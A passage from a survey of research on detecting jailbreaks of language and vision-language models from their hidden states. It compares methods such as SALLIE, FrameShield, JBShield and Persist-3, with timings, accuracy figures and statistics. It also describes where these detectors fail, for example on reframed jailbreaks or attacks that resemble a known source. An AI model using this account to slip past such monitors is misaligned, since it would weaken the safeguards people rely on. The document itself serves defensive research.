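The main advantage of neighbour detectors is that they don't have to generate text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, including the model's own processing of the prompt. If the detector uses the hidden states of the model it protects, the model has to do that processing anyway, so only the neighbour search adds time. The search took 43 milliseconds on Gemma-3 and 420 on Phi-3.5, where the stored vectors were eight times as long. JailGuard, which makes altered copies of a prompt much as BEYOND does with images, took about 13 seconds because it generates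 eight answers and compares them.

SALLIE's stores took between 3.3 and 10.7 GB per model. Most of this was for image vectors, which the best settings left uncompressed. On Gemma-3, compressing each image vector to 64 numbers would reduce the image store from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB, with almost no loss of accuracy on the validation data.

Hidden states can also reveal attacks without a neighbour search. In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) detect jailbreaks of vision-language models using particular units in the network, which they call JailNeurons. They argue that earlier methods either detect only certain types of attack or are too slow for practical use.

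### Do jailbreaks share one region?

If all jailbreaks had similar hidden states, a store of known ones would also help to catch new ones. The evidence is mixed.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted the hidden states of seven families of jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They caution that the plots can't show whether the families share a direction that separates them from harmless prompts, because the plots have only three dimensions and the hidden states have thousands.

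Kadali and Papalexakis found a much clearer separation. They broke the hidden states of several models into a small number of patterns and plotted each prompt by how strongly each pattern appeared in it. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. The choice of prompts could explain the difference between the two studies, because harmless prompts that differ from jailbreaks in length or style are easier to separate than those in XSTest. The gap may also look larger than it is, because they plotted the prompts with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances.

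A neighbour detector can recognise seven families of jailbreaks even if they form seven separate clusters, as long as the store has examples from each. It has difficulty when an eighth family falls outside those clusters, particularly among harmless prompts.

Attacks within a family can also vary a great deal. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, studied jailbreaks that keep the same harmful goal but change the framing, for example by presenting the request as part of a film script. They used GPT-4.1 to create new combinations of goals and framings from existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

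JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses hidden states, had an accuracy of 91% on the original jailbreak benchmark but 60% on the expanded collection when tested on Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell from 88% to 71%, while on Llama-3-8B it barely changed, from 77% to 75%. Across eight models, its accuracy on the expanded collection ranged from 59% to 75%.

The detector FrameShield uses a small trained network to try to separate a prompt's framing from its goal, splitting each hidden state into one vector for each. It then measures how far the framing vector is from those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless framings. Its accuracy was 74% to 94% when the layer was chosen separately for each model.

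This suggests that jailbreak framings have something in common, even if only that they differ from ordinary ones. But the network's training data included jailbreaks from the same collection, and Farzam and colleagues used harmful prompts to choose the layer. The detector as a whole therefore relies on attack data, even though FrameShield's reference examples contain no attacks. The split between goal and framing is also incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18%.

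### Recognising that a source is new

Qian and colleagues instead test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a source the defender already knows. They define a source as one attack method used against one model.

The Persist-3 system stores a summary of each known source instead of searching for neighbours. It compresses the hidden states to at most 32 numbers and computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to each source. It then converts each distance into a conformal p-value, as DkNN does with its neighbour counts, but with separate calibration prompts for each source. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source, and the system measures this evidence as −ln p, so a p-value of 0.05 counts as 3.0. For each source, it averages the evidence over the last ten prompts, then keeps the lowest average. The system raises an alarm if this lowest average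 stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row.

Suppose the averages for three known sources are 3.9, 3.0 and 0.9, and the threshold is 2. The system raises no alarm, because the third source fits the prompts well. With a third average of 2.8, no known source would fit, and the system would raise an alarm if this lasted. This resembles DkNN's credibility score, which is low only when every possible label has poor support.

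The separation of a new source is its lowest average evidence minus the threshold. In the example, it is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 in the first case and 2.8 − 2 = 0.8 in the second. Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, holding out one at a time and treating the other ten as known. Across the eleven, separation had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate.

The separation and the alarm should correlate closely because both come from the same p-values and threshold. A defender also can't compute a new attack's separation before seeing examples of it. The result does confirm that an attack closely resembling one known source is hard to recognise as new, however different it is from the rest.

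The image detectors' results also depended on where a new attack landed relative to the stored examples. An unseen attack that lands near stored attacks should be easier for a detector such as LNG or RCS-KCD to catch, but it is harder for Persist-3, which detects novelty rather than malice. A defender could use both kinds of system, since Persist-3 is strongest on attacks far from the stored ones, where the other detectors are weakest. Persist-3 can't replace an ordinary detector, because it doesn't separate attacks from harmless prompts.

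Persist-3 had a modest detection rate. When streams of 1,000 prompts switched to an unseen source halfway through, it raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of them. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream did so in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known source.

Qian and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance of detection. The limit approaches 100% as the window of recent prompts grows, but it is weak for short windows. With ten known sources, 100 calibration prompts for each and a separation of 1, the window must contain 61 prompts to guarantee a 90% chance of detection, and a window of ten gives no guarantee.

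In a replay of recorded attacks, adding Persist-3 to an existing filter, Prompt Guard 2, raised the share of successful jailbreaks intercepted from 30.4% to 37.4%. The combined system sent an extra 12.1% of prompts for stricter review, and about one in 19 of these was a successful attack that the filter had missed. The calculation assumes that stricter review would have stopped every one of these attacks.

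### Attackers who know about the detector

Researchers have also designed attacks that evade detectors based on hidden states. Azov and colleagues did not test SALLIE or RCS-KCD against attackers who adapt to the detector, so their results apply only to attackers who don't.
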